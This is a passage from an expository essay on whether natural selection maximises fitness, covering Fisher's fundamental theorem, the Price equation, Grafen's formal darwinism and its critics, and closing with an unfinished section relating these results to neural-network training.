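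Recombination is responsible. Sexual reproduction can give offspring a new combination of their parents' alleles, and a combination that worked well in a parent can be lost. A simpler model than Moran's shows the effect. Suppose a sexual species has a single copy of each gene, the combinations AB and ab have fitness 1, and the mixed combinations Ab and aB have fitness 0.5. Offspring inherit the two genes independently. If half the population is AB and half is ab, mean fitness is 1. Half of all matings then pair an AB with an ab, and half of the offspring from those matings are mixed. The next generation is therefore one-quarter mixed, with a mean fitness of 0.875.

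Selection now raises the share of good combinations from 75% to 86% among the survivors that breed, but mating then cuts it to 68%, and mean fitness falls again, to 0.84. Mean fitness eventually settles at 0.82, where selection restores good combinations as fast as recombination breaks them up. Each allele stays at a frequency of exactly one half throughout, so the decline does not show in the allele frequencies. This equilibrium is unstable, because a slight excess of AB over ab would grow until AB had taken over. But the initial fall in mean fitness does not require AB and ab to be equally common.

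Birch explains the general problem similarly. Selection favours an allele if its current carriers are fitter on average than other organisms, whatever combinations of alleles their offspring later inherit.

Some two-locus populations never settle into a steady state. Hastings (1981), in *Stable cycling in discrete-time genetic models*, searched numerically for cases where a steady state gives way to a repeating cycle, and found stable cycles even though each genotype's fitness was constant. He warned that what looks like selection in one direction may be part of such a cycle. Akin (1982), in *Cycling in Simple Genetic Systems*, also described stable cycles, which arise from the interaction between recombination and selection. As in the xy game, mean fitness can't rise all the way round a cycle, because no function of the system's state can.

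Hastings (1987), in *Monotonic Change of the Mean Phenotype in Two-Locus Models*, studied another class of two-locus models, which are symmetric and in which selection favours an intermediate value of a trait, such as a middling body size. He proved that the average value of the trait always moves towards the optimum. Mean fitness does not always change in the same direction, because it also depends on how widely individuals are spread around the average. Hastings used the average trait to prove where these populations end up, which is how Lyapunov functions are usually used.

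### When fitness depends on what others do

The models so far give each genotype a constant fitness. In nature, a trait's success often depends on how common it is, and mean fitness can then fall even without sex or recombination.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a standard example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose that organisms inherit one of the two strategies from a single parent, meet at random, and leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. If a share x of the population cooperates, the average payoffs are

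cooperator: 3x

defector: 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x

whole population: x · 3x + (1 − x)(1 + 4x) = 1 + 3x − x²

Defectors do better than cooperators at every x, so selection removes the cooperators. But the population's mean payoff rises with the proportion of cooperators, from 1 at x = 0 to 2.89 at x = 0.9. Starting from x = 0.9, selection reduces the cooperators to less than 1% of the population in eight generations, and the mean payoff falls to 1.02. The stable equilibrium, where everyone defects, has the lowest mean payoff of any mixture, so both MAX-A and MAX-B fail.

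The share of cooperators, x, is nevertheless a Lyapunov function for this population. It falls in every generation unless it is 0 or 1, when there is only one type. Yet no individual has the goal of reducing the number of cooperators, and every defector would be better off with more of them to exploit. Selection can therefore change a quantity steadily in one direction without organisms acting as if they want that change.

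The claim about individuals at equilibrium still holds in this example. When everyone defects, each organism is doing the best it can given what the others do, because a lone cooperator would get 0 instead of 1. This is called a Nash equilibrium. Birch sees the main attraction of MAX-C as its ability to allow for such cases, where individuals do as well as they can in a population that does badly. Grafen has tried to prove formal links between selection and individual optimisation. In Hammerstein's "streetcar" theory, new mutations eventually remove the genetic obstacles to individual optimisation.

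Evolution can also lead a population to a trait that is worse than all the alternatives near it. Let s(y | x) be the growth rate of a few mutants with trait y among residents with trait x, and suppose that

s(y | x) = (y − x)(y − 2x)

If the residents have x = 1, mutants at 0.9 increase at a rate of 0.11, while mutants at 1.1 decline at a rate of 0.09. Small mutations therefore move the population down towards 0, and a population that starts below 0 moves up towards it. But at 0, s(y | 0) = y², which is positive for every mutant, so selection has led the residents to a fitness minimum. Mutants at 0.1 can also increase among residents at −0.1, and vice versa, so neither type drives out the other and the population splits in two. This might happen to birds with medium-sized beaks if so many of them compete for medium-sized seeds that a slightly larger or smaller beak is an advantage.

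Biologists call such a trait value an evolutionary branching point. Birch points out that branching points are still counterexamples to MAX-A under standard definitions of stability, because populations near a branching point converge on it. A stricter definition, which requires that no mutant can spread, would exclude branching points, but the Prisoner's Dilemma would still be a counterexample because no cooperator can spread among defectors.

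### Fisher's fundamental theorem

The best-known argument that selection raises fitness is the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher stated in 1930. According to the theorem, a species' fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness. By this Fisher meant the additive genetic variance, the part of the variation in fitness predictable by adding up a separate contribution from each allele. A variance can't be negative, so Wright and many others took the theorem to imply that mean fitness never falls.

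The examples above show that the theorem is false on that reading. Fisher rejected the reading, and in 1941 he constructed his own example in which mean fitness falls. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, argues that Wright's and Fisher's theories are not rivals, because Wright was modelling the dynamics of evolution in actual populations and Fisher's theorem is a different kind of result.

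The solution came from Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*. Price showed that Fisher was describing only part of the change in mean fitness, the part "ascribable to natural selection", and had usually left those words out. The part is easiest to define for one locus and separate generations, as Birch does. Give each allele i an average effect βᵢ, choosing the values so that the sums βᵢ + βⱼ fit the genotypes' fitnesses as closely as possible. If Pᵢ is the frequency of allele i, mean fitness is

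W̄ = 2 Σ Pᵢβᵢ

Both the frequencies and the average effects can change from one generation to the next. Writing the new values with a prime, the total change is

ΔW̄ = 2 Σ (P′ᵢβ′ᵢ − Pᵢβᵢ)

Fisher's partial change uses the new frequencies but keeps the old effects, and the theorem gives its size:

2 Σ (P′ᵢ − Pᵢ)βᵢ = (additive genetic variance in fitness) / W̄

Ewens and Lessard (2015) explain in *On the interpretation and relevance of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* that there is no division by mean fitness in continuous time.

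In the first example, with survival rates of 90%, 60% and 30%, the average effects are 0.45 for A and 0.15 for a. They don't change as A spreads, so the partial change equals the total change. Dividing the additive variance of 0.045 by the mean of 0.6 gives 0.075, which matches the observed rise of 7.5 percentage points. In the example with the combinations AB and ab, neither allele at either locus has an average advantage. The additive variance and the partial change are therefore both zero, although mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.875 in one generation.

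The two quantities differ most clearly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where all the variance counts as additive because offspring copy one parent. The table shows how the population changes, starting from x = 0.9.

| Generation | Share of cooperators | Mean payoff | Fisher's partial change over the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.89 | +0.11 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.69 | +0.21 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 2.21 | +0.25 |
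| 6 | 0.16 | 1.45 | +0.12 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 1.02 | +0.01 |

The partial change is positive in every generation. Over the first eight generations these increases add up to 1.35, while the actual mean falls by 1.87. Replacing cooperators with defectors would raise the mean if each type kept its old payoff, but having more defectors lowers both types' payoffs. Price concluded that selection always improves a species' fitness for the conditions that existed a moment earlier. Since those conditions keep changing, he thought that mean fitness, measured by any fixed standard, was about as likely to fall as to rise.

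Price also explained why Fisher cared so little about the total. In continuous time, fitness is a growth rate, and a species whose growth rate stayed far from zero would either die out or overrun the earth. Fisher's equation for the total change, as Price rearranges it, is

dM/dt = W − D − M/C

where M is mean fitness, W the genetic variance, D the rate at which the environment deteriorates, and M/C the effect of population pressure, with C a constant. If W and D stay constant, M settles at C(W − D) and stops rising, even though selection is still contributing W at every moment. Grafen, in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, generalises this model to let the variance, the deterioration and the population size change over time.

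### Is the partial change the effect of selection?

The mathematics of the theorem is settled, but its meaning is still disputed. If Fisher's partial change is the effect of natural selection, then selection always pushes mean fitness up, and MAX-B is true even when other effects outweigh the push. Frank and Grafen accept that the partial change is the effect of selection, but Ewens and Birch do not.

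In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Grafen (2018) divides the total change in mean fitness into three components and argues that only Fisher's, the additive component, is due to selection. Grafen excludes the change that arises when a genotype's fitness differs from one year to the next, because selection works without foresight and has already acted by the time the fitnesses change. The remaining component comes from changes in how alleles combine into genotypes, which can occur without selection. For example, when plants fertilise themselves, half the offspring of heterozygotes (plants with two different alleles) are homozygotes (plants with two identical ones). If heterozygotes are shorter than the average of the two homozygotes, the population gets taller even though every plant leaves the same number of offspring. A measure of selection should be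 zero in that case, as the additive component is.

Birch objects that selection itself often changes the average effects of alleles by changing how common they are. In the first generation of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Fisher's partial change is +0.11 and the fall in payoffs contributes −0.19. The payoffs fall only because selection has removed cooperators. If the change that selection causes includes the consequences of the new frequencies, then selection lowered mean fitness.

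The philosopher Samir Okasha takes a middle position, suggesting that the partial change is the effect of selection acting in a constant environment, where "environment" includes the frequencies of all the genes. Fisher used the word in this broad way, and it makes some sense because the other genes are part of any single allele's surroundings. Birch replies that selection can't act in a constant environment of this kind, because selection changes the gene frequencies. Okasha's claim describes a situation that never arises when those changes affect fitness, and repeats what was already known about MAX-B when they don't.

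Grafen's argument gives a good reason for isolating the additive component, especially for anyone who wants to know which alleles selection is favouring at a given moment. It doesn't establish MAX-B in the adaptive-landscape sense, in which selection is supposed to move a population to a higher point on the landscape, and Grafen defers the question of fitness maximisation. Birch describes a more modest interpretation proposed by Ewens, in which the partial change is the part that one can calculate without knowing who mates with whom. Ewens and Lessard are unhappy with both of the usual interpretations, which attribute the partial change to gene frequencies or to selection, and they are also negative about the theorem's long-term relevance.

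### When does evolution maximise anything?

Even if evolution doesn't maximise mean fitness, it might maximise something else. In *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) work out when it does. They call a function φ of an organism's traits an optimisation principle if, for any limits on the available traits, maximising φ within those limits gives the outcome of evolution. The same φ has to work for all limits, because otherwise one could work out where evolution ends and then invent a function with its peak there, which would explain nothing.

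Their conditions concern which types can invade which. A type can invade another if a few mutants of the first type would increase in a population of the second. If φ is an optimisation principle, Y can invade X exactly when φ(Y) is greater than φ(X). No optimisation principle exists if two types can invade each other, as they do near the branching point above, because each would need the higher φ. A cycle like rock-scissors-paper, where Y invades X, Z invades Y and X invades Z, also rules one out. Conversely, under mild assumptions about continuity, an optimisation principle does exist if neither of these occurs and no two types each prevent the other from invading, provided the definitions also cover ties.

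Equivalently, an optimisation principle exists if and only if a single number captures everything about the environment that determines whether a type grows or declines, and a higher number is better for every type. The winner is the type that can survive at the lowest value. Gyllenberg and colleagues call this a pessimisation principle, because evolution makes the environment as bad as it can be while still supporting at least one type.

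In one of their models, a type multiplies its numbers by a·fᵇ in each time step, where a is its growth in ideal conditions, b is its sensitivity to crowding, and f falls from 1 towards 0 as the environment gets more crowded. A type with a = 10 and b = 2 grows until f is about 0.32, when its numbers stay level because 10 · 0.32² is roughly 1. A type with a = 5 and b = 1 can then invade, because it multiplies by 5 · 0.32 = 1.6 in each step. It grows until f reaches 0.2, where the original type multiplies by only 10 · 0.2² = 0.4 and dies out. Evolution in this model maximises ln(a)/b, even though the winner multiplies by only half as much in ideal conditions as the type it replaced. The winner's long-run growth rate is zero, as the loser's was before the invasion, so comparing the growth rates of established populations would show no improvement.

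The Prisoner's Dilemma also has an optimisation principle. Defectors can invade a population of cooperators, but cooperators can't invade a population of defectors, so selection maximises any function that ranks defection above cooperation. The mean payoff can still fall as defectors spread.

Gyllenberg and colleagues call such cases "highly nongeneric", meaning that they depend on special features which most models lack. Textbooks often say that evolution maximises a population's growth rate r or an organism's lifetime number of offspring, R₀, but each claim requires its own condition. Evolution maximises r, for instance, if the only effect of crowding is to add a death rate that is the same for every type and every stage of life. Gyllenberg and colleagues suspect that optimisation models are common because biologists simplify to make the mathematics easier. Most of their theory is for organisms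 that reproduce asexually or carry one copy of each gene, and extending it to species with two copies takes further assumptions.

Gyllenberg and colleagues offer an explanation for why optimisation models succeed in behavioural biology despite these results. Once evolution has reached a type that no mutant can invade, that type has the highest fitness of any available in the environment it has created. A biologist who measures this environment and calculates the best trait for it will often get the right answer. The calculation can't predict what would evolve under a new fishing regime or a warmer climate, because the environment would change along with the population, and the biologist would first have to know where both would end up.

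## What does Grafen's formal darwinism prove?

Biologists who treat animals as if they maximised their fitness often get the right answer, but population genetics has no accepted theorem that justifies the practice. Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, set out in 1999 to prove one. *The formal Darwinism project*, his 2007 progress report, describes a new kind of argument that links "the mathematics of motion and the mathematics of optimization". The motion is the change in gene frequencies from one generation to the next, and the optimisation is an individual organism's choice among the traits it could have. Such a proof would also help to define fitness as whatever quantity organisms turn out to act as if they are maximising.

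### Why mean fitness is the wrong quantity

Mean fitness may not offer a shortcut to this proof when an organism's fitness depends on what others do. Grafen points out in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999) that no single quantity need then be both a Lyapunov function for the population and a measure of how well adapted each organism is. Mean fitness had looked like a shortcut because it seemed to be both.

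In 2008 Grafen went further and called mean fitness a "false trail" even in the special cases where it never falls. To use mean fitness m as a maximand, one would have to write the programme

max m(x), with x ∈ N(x)

where x is the genetic state of the population and N(x) is a set of states near it. The options in this programme are gene frequencies. But a biologist who asks why an animal's eye is nearly spherical is comparing it with other shapes that the eye could have had. Eye shape can differ from one animal to the next, whereas gene frequencies belong to the whole population and no animal can choose them. For this reason Grafen, in *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), denies that Lyapunov functions or gradient functions (functions whose slope gives the direction of change) represent what biologists mean by fitness maximisation.

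If Grafen is right, Moran's proof that mean fitness can fall doesn't refute the biologists' claim, and a proof that mean fitness always rises wouldn't have established the claim either.

### The Price equation

For the mathematics of motion, Grafen uses an equation that Price published in 1970. It comes from counting gene copies. Suppose that a biologist counts a population of n individuals and counts again a generation later, when everyone present is an offspring of someone in the first count. Three numbers describe each individual i:

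- pᵢ is the share of its copies of some gene that are the allele A (0, ½ or 1 in a species with two copies).
- wᵢ is the number of its successful gametes, meaning the eggs or sperm that went into offspring present at the second count.
- Δpᵢ is the share of A among those gametes minus pᵢ.

The frequency of A among the offspring is then

p′ = Σ wᵢ(pᵢ + Δpᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Let p̄ be the frequency of A among the parents. Subtracting it from both sides gives the change:

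Δp̄ = Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄ + Δpᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Multiplying both sides by the average number of successful gametes, w̄ = (1/n) Σ wᵢ, gives

w̄ · Δp̄ = (1/n) Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄) + (1/n) Σ wᵢΔpᵢ

The first sum, divided by n, is the covariance of w and p, which is positive if individuals with more copies of A tend to leave more gametes. The second is a plain average, written E. Dividing by w̄ produces the Price equation:

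Δp̄ = Cov(wᵢ/w̄, pᵢ) + E[(wᵢ/w̄) · Δpᵢ]

The covariance is the contribution of selection, and the other term is the contribution of transmission from parent to gamete.

Suppose that four plants have A-shares of 1, ½, ½ and 0, and leave 4, 2, 2 and 0 successful gametes. The covariance term is 0.25. If half of each mixed plant's successful gametes carry A, the transmission term is zero and the frequency of A rises from 50% to 75%. If by luck all of them carry A, the transmission term adds another 0.25 and the frequency reaches 100%.

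Because the equation holds for every allele, it also holds for any weighted sum of allele frequencies, as long as all the genes involved have the same pattern of inheritance. Grafen calls such a sum a p-score. A plant's p-score for height, for example, might add a certain number of centimetres for each allele that makes plants taller.

The Price equation is true of so many populations because it takes the numbers of successful gametes as given. Grafen compares it to an accounting identity. It also gives only the change in an average. To apply it again to the next generation, we would first have to know how the gametes combined into offspring. Grafen accepts this limitation because it lets his results hold for any number of genes, however they interact.

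### Two links between selection and optimality

To represent an organism's options, Grafen adds a model of how traits affect reproduction. In the simplest version, an organism's genes determine its phenotype φ, and the phenotype alone determines its number of successful gametes, f(φ). The optimisation programme is, as before, to maximise f(φ) over Φ, the set of phenotypes an organism could have. Grafen then defines two conditions using only gene frequencies.

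There is "no scope for selection" if the average of every possible p-score stays the same. A possible p-score is any assignment of numbers to individuals, whether or not the population contains a gene that matches it.

There is "no potential for selection" if no phenotype in Φ would spread if it appeared. To test for this, take a population in which everyone has the same fitness and give one individual, h, a new phenotype α. Let the p-score be 1 for h and 0 for everyone else. With fair transmission, the Price equation becomes

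w̄ · Δp̄ = ((n − 1)/n²) · (f(α) − f(φₕ))

so the p-score increases only if α leaves more successful gametes than h's old phenotype did. No potential for selection therefore means that f(α) ≤ f(φₕ) for every α in Φ and every individual h.

The first link goes from optimality to gene frequencies. If every individual solves the programme, they all have the same fitness, because an individual with less than the highest fitness would not be solving it. Fitness then has zero covariance with any p-score, and fair transmission makes the other term of the Price equation zero, so there is no scope for selection. There is also no potential for selection, because no phenotype in Φ has higher fitness than a solution.

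The converse starts from gene frequencies. Suppose there is neither scope nor potential for selection. Fair transmission again removes the transmission term, so w has zero covariance with every possible p-score. One possible p-score is proportional to w itself, so the variance of w must be zero and everyone has the same fitness. Because there is no potential for selection, no phenotype in Φ would do better, so every individual solves the programme.

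Grafen calls these results "very obvious". He spells them out because the same steps can be adapted to harder cases, where the right maximand is less obvious.

Grafen's 2002 paper also has two links for populations that are not at an optimum. If all individuals fall equally short of the best phenotype, there is no scope for selection, but there is potential for selection. If individuals differ in fitness, there is scope for selection, and the expected change in every gene frequency equals its covariance with relative fitness. Grafen's 2006 papers extend such links to social behaviour and to offspring of different sexes or sizes.

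One quantity therefore governs selection on all of an organism's traits. Grafen concludes that the liver, kidneys, heart, brain and skin should work together as if they had a common goal. The exceptions are genes with a different pattern of inheritance. For instance, fathers pass the Y chromosome only to sons, so having daughters does not spread the genes on it, and those genes have a different maximand.

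### Adding chance

In the simple model, a phenotype always leads to the same number of successful gametes. To allow for luck, Grafen lists the possible states of nature, each with its probability. A state s specifies everything that chance decides, from the weather to which alleles end up in which gametes. The transmission term was only roughly zero in the simple model, because a mixed plant can by luck pass on A more than half the time. Averaged over all states, it is exactly zero under fair transmission, which leaves

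E[Δp̄] = Cov(pᵢ, E[wᵢ/w̄])

The links now hold with a new maximand:

Σ τₛ · f(φ, s) / w̄ₛ

where τₛ is the probability of state s, f(φ, s) is the number of successful gametes that phenotype φ would produce in that state, and w̄ₛ is the population's average in the same state. This is an organism's expected reproductive success relative to the population mean.

Dividing by w̄ₛ can change which phenotype is best. Suppose that good and bad years are equally likely, and that members of a large population leave 4 offspring in a good year and 1 in a bad year. A rare mutant leaves an average of 3 in a good year and 1.5 in a bad year. Its overall average is 2.25, below the population's 2.5. But relative to the population it scores 0.75 in good years and 1.5 in bad years, an average of 1.125, while the others score 1. We should therefore expect the mutant to spread. Grafen's explanation is that an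 offspring counts for more when there are few others. One offspring is 10% of a population of ten, whereas a thousand offspring are only 0.1% of a population of a million.

Geneticists already knew that in a variable environment the successful genotype is the one with the highest geometric mean fitness, which measures compound growth over many generations. Biologists had therefore thought that such environments didn't allow a simple account of what an individual maximises. Grafen's 1999 paper uses a model by John McNamara to argue that the strategy with the highest geometric mean also has the highest expected success relative to a population that plays that strategy. The argument assumes that organisms can adopt any random mixture of the available strategies.

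### Assumptions and omissions

Unbiased transmission requires every allele in a parent to have a fair chance of entering each successful gamete. Some genes break this rule by getting into more than their share of eggs or sperm. Grafen also assumes that any two individuals with the same phenotype face the same distribution of luck, which he calls strategic equivalence. Lightning may kill one and spare the other, but each must have had the same chance of being struck. Without this assumption, individuals would face different problems, and a single optimisation programme could not represent them all.

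The model has no mutation, which Grafen argues is rare enough in nature to make little difference. The simple model also has no sexes or other classes of individual, and its generations don't overlap. *Foundations of a mathematical theory of darwinism* (2014) adds classes and overlapping generations but still leaves out social interactions.

Social interactions between relatives need a new maximand. Suppose an animal can give up one offspring so that its full sibling has three more. Full siblings have a one-half chance of inheriting the same copy of a gene from a given parent, so the expected effect on a gene for helping is −1 + ½ · 3 = +0.5, and the gene can spread even though the helper has fewer offspring. The Price equation remains true, but an individual's number of successful gametes now depends partly on its relatives' behaviour, which it doesn't control.

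The biologist W. D. Hamilton dealt with this problem in 1964 by defining inclusive fitness. This is the number of offspring an individual would have without effects from others, plus the effects of its actions on everyone's number of offspring, each weighted by relatedness. As Birch explains, Grafen later proved that all four links hold for social behaviour if inclusive fitness is the maximand. Without social behaviour, inclusive fitness is the individual's own number of offspring. The proof allows any number of kinds of social action, but it assumes that their effects are additive, so that help from two siblings is worth exactly the sum of what each would provide alone.

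### A test on sickle-cell selection

Sickle-cell selection is a hard case for any claim that evolution produces optimal organisms. A person with one copy of the sickle allele S and one of the normal allele A has some protection against malaria, while a person with two copies of S has sickle-cell anaemia. Suppose the fitnesses are 0.9 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS.

Let q be the frequency of S. With random mating, a copy of S is paired with A with probability 1 − q and with another S with probability q, so its average fitness is (1 − q) + 0.2q = 1 − 0.8q. The average fitness of a copy of A is 0.9(1 − q) + q = 0.9 + 0.1q. The two are equal when q is 1/9. Below that frequency S does better than A and becomes more common, and above it S does worse, so the equilibrium is stable.

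| Genotype | Fitness | Share of individuals at birth |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.9 | 79.0% |
| AS | 1 | 19.8% |
| SS | 0.2 | 1.2% |

Gene frequencies are not changing, yet about four in five individuals do not have the best phenotype. This does not contradict Grafen's proof, because the link from gene frequencies to optimality assumes that there is no scope for selection and no potential for selection, and here there is both. There is scope in Grafen's broad sense because, if the p-score is 1 for AS individuals and 0 for the rest, and parents pass it on fairly, its average rises from 19.8% to 21.7% in a generation. There is potential because an AA individual with the AS phenotype would have a fitness of 1 instead of 0.9. In his 2002 paper, Grafen names the second assumption as the one that fails, while Birch points out that both do.

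The claim that differences in fitness always create scope for selection depends on the broad sense of "scope". If only actual genes counted, the equilibrium above would be a counterexample. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, say that using the broad sense seems "a rather devious way of forging a link", and note that Grafen left the claim out of his 2014 version of the links.

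The reverse problem arises if every individual starts as AS. All then have the best phenotype, so there is neither scope nor potential for selection. But after one round of random mating, a quarter of the offspring are AA and a quarter are SS, and mean fitness drops from 1 to 0.775. Selection then lowers the frequency of S from one half towards 1/9. Grafen discusses a case like this. The links hold in the first generation, but they don't imply that the population will stay at the optimum.

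### The 2014 exchange

In 2014 *Biology and Philosophy* published Grafen's outline of the project with commentaries and his reply. Much of the disagreement is about what the links are useful for. *Has Grafen formalized Darwin?* (Birch 2014) considers the claim that the project formalises Darwin's central argument. Birch rejects that claim in a later review.

In that review, Birch uses the two sickle-cell cases to argue that the links don't show that organisms are optimal at equilibrium. The first case shows that a stable equilibrium doesn't require the absence of scope and potential for selection, and the second shows that this absence doesn't guarantee a stable equilibrium. Birch also denies that the links for evolving populations show movement towards an optimum. In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, each gene spreads because its carriers are fitter at the time, as the links require, but the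 organisms never get closer to any lasting optimum.

Okasha and Paternotte ask what behavioural ecologists would need from a theorem. Ecologists assume that a wide enough range of phenotypes is available, and that genetics doesn't stop the best one from taking over. Grafen's links hold whether or not these assumptions are true, so they can't support either. Grafen calls cases like sickle-cell selection exceptional. Okasha and Paternotte find no basis for this in the links, since interactions between genes are common. The success of behavioural ecology might show that such cases are rare, but then that success, not the links, would justify the assumption about genetics.

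Grafen tried to separate ordinary cases from exceptional ones by asking whether a link holds "trivially", meaning that its "if" clause is false. Okasha and Paternotte show that this can't work. The "if" clauses of three of the links are that all individuals are optimal, that all fall short equally, and that they differ in fitness. Exactly one of these is true in any population, so the other two links hold trivially.

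Warren Ewens, the population geneticist who helped to revive Fisher's theorem, also objects to talk of maximisation. Birch cites his commentary for the view that a rule about the direction of change isn't a maximisation principle, because it doesn't imply that anything is at a maximum when change stops. Ewens also disagrees with Grafen over Fisher's partial change, and this affects the links because they leave out changes caused by how genes combine in offspring. Grafen defended his position in 2002 by arguing that selection designs organisms by changing gene frequencies, while mating patterns and the reshuffling of genes contribute nothing to design. This is a reasonable argument for studying gene frequencies separately, but it doesn't show that organisms end up well designed, because reshuffling can undo what selection has achieved.

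Other critics focus on social behaviour and frequency dependence. Laurent Lehmann and François Rousset argue that when social effects aren't additive, one can still construct a function that individuals act as if they are maximising, but it is no longer their fitness or fecundity. They also see a conflict between Grafen's inclusive-fitness results and established results on evolutionarily stable strategies (strategies that no rare mutant can invade). Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, finds it implausible that selection maximises anything closely related to fitness when fitness depends on how common each type is. Okasha and Paternotte add that populations don't always evolve to an evolutionarily stable strategy even when one exists, so links like Grafen's will be hard to prove for games. Andy Gardner and John Welch suggested in 2011 that the current mix of phenotypes could count as part of the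 environment that all individuals share, but as Birch notes, the best phenotype may then change every generation.

In *The formal darwinism project in outline: response to commentaries* (2014), Grafen admits to some overselling, especially about whether the project covers all organic design. He leaves open whether an optimisation programme is the right way to represent design, and emphatically rejects all claims of substantive technical error. But Birch, Okasha and Paternotte accept the proofs, so defending the proofs as correct doesn't answer the objection that they fail to justify what behavioural ecologists do. Grafen had been more cautious in 2008, when he wrote that the links don't state when a population will consist of optimal individuals, or whether one should expect it to.

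Grafen did welcome Okasha and Paternotte's suggestion to treat the links as axioms that any definition of fitness must satisfy. The link for populations whose members differ in fitness fixes the maximand up to an additive constant. Suppose two candidates, F and G, both satisfy it. They must have the same covariance with every p-score, so F − G has zero covariance with every p-score, including one proportional to F − G itself. The variance of F − G is therefore zero, which means F and G differ by the same amount for every individual. This result shows what fitness must be if organisms maximise it, but it doesn't show that they do.

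### Hammerstein's streetcar

In 1996, Peter Hammerstein defended individual optimisation with a different argument, which relies on the mutations that Grafen leaves out. He compared an evolving population to a streetcar that may make several temporary stops before its final one. Genetic details determine the temporary stops, but the final stop depends mainly on which phenotypes do best. Hammerstein argued that the final stop is a Nash equilibrium.

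On this view, the sickle-cell equilibrium is temporary. Suppose a mutation produces an allele that gives all its carriers the AS phenotype, whatever their other allele. Its carriers have a fitness of 1 in a population with a mean of 0.911, so while the allele is rare, its frequency increases by almost 10% per generation and doubles in seven or eight generations. It eventually replaces both A and S, and every individual then has a fitness of 1.

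Whether this happens depends on facts outside the theory. The right mutation has to occur, and malaria has to last long enough for the new allele to spread. If malaria disappeared first, AA would become the best genotype and selection would remove S. Birch cites Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who expect optimal outcomes only if selection on a trait stays the same while the population moves slowly from one genetic equilibrium to the next. They expect a population in a newly colonised habitat to be near a short-term equilibrium that need not be optimal.

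Grafen can't simply add this argument to his own, because without mutation the new allele never appears, and the sickle-cell equilibrium is then as stable as any other. Birch suggests a narrower kind of theorem, which would give the mating patterns, mutation rates and social structures under which selection solves a given optimisation programme. If biologists then found a trait close to the optimum, they could infer that such conditions probably held while it evolved, and look for independent evidence of them.

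## Do the evolutionary results carry over to neural networks?

Some of the mathematics of natural selection also describes the training of neural networks. If Grafen's links between selection and optimality held for training too, they would give a general reason to expect trained systems to act as if they were maximising their reward. So far, the shared mathematics covers only how systems change, which is not enough to establish those links.

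### One formula for selection and training

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a formula that fits both processes:

Δθ̄ = Mf + b + ξ

In biology, θ̄ is the average of each trait in a population, and in machine learning it is the network's weights. The force f is the slope of performance, and the metric M determines how far a given force moves each trait or weight. The bias b covers other directed changes, and ξ is random noise that averages to zero.

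The derivation starts from the Price equation, with fitness w scaled so that its average is 1:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E[w · Δθ]

The straight line that best predicts fitness from the trait has slope f = Cov(w, θ)/Var(θ), so the covariance term of the Price equation equals Var(θ) · f, and the variance corresponds to M. With several traits, M is their covariance matrix. The equation's other term becomes b, and Frank then adds the noise. For example, if three equally common types have trait values of 1, 2 and 3 and relative fitnesses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the variance is 2/3 and the slope is 0.5, so the covariance term raises the average trait by 1/3, from 2 to 2.33.

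A network in training usually has only one set of weights at a time. In a population of one, the covariance is zero, so the whole change falls in the Price equation's transmission term. Taken literally, this means that gradient descent involves no selection. Frank avoids this by considering a population that clusters ever more tightly around its average. The slope of the fitted line then becomes an ordinary gradient, and M can be any suitable matrix, even if it isn't a variance.

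For gradient descent, M is the step size, f is the downhill slope of the loss, and b is zero. Random batches add the noise. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's recent gradients were, and this scaling goes into M. Adam's momentum, which keeps the weights moving in the direction of past gradients, goes into b.

Frank describes the law as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". He values it because it lets people compare methods from different fields. It can't show that training maximises anything, because b can be chosen to account for any movement. Suppose increasing a certain weight now lowers performance, with a slope of −0.2, but the running average of past slopes is +0.4. With Adam's usual setting, the new average is 0.1 · (−0.2) + 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.34, so Adam increases the weight and performance gets worse, at least at first.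 The formula fits this step as well as any other. With a large enough b, it would even fit a rule that always made performance worse.

The force term does have a guaranteed direction, because by itself it changes performance by about fᵀMf, which is never negative when M is a proper metric. Frank relates this to Fisher's fundamental theorem. But the guarantee assumes that the slope stays constant during a step, and performance can fall when it doesn't. In the earlier example with a curvature of 20 and a step size of 0.11, the slope at w = 1 is 20. A step would lower the loss by 0.11 · 20² = 44 if the slope stayed constant, but it raises the loss from 10 to 14.4. Fisher's partial change can likewise be positive while mean fitness falls, because it holds the average effects of alleles fixed.

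### Training as a simulation of evolution

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls Frank's law "taxonomic rather than generative". We can use the law to label the parts of a training method, but not to determine whether any evolving population would change in the same way. Grimmer therefore starts with a population and derives the training method from it.

In his model, organisms reproduce asexually and each genotype is a list of numbers. Selection multiplies the number of organisms with each genotype by that genotype's fitness, and mutation then adds random changes with variance μ² in every direction. A small bell-shaped cluster of genotypes with centre φ and variance σ² moves, to a good approximation, by

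φ_new = φ + σ² · ∇log F(φ)

where F is fitness. This is gradient ascent on log fitness, with the cluster's variance as the step size. If log fitness is minus the loss, it is gradient descent on the loss. Fitness can also vary between generations, which corresponds to training on a different random batch at each step.

Mutation keeps widening the cluster, and the approximation fails once the cluster is too wide. Grimmer deals with this by following a randomly chosen part of the cluster. The choice shifts the centre at random, and this is the model's version of genetic drift. The variance of the shift has to be

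μ² − (σ²_new − σ²_old)

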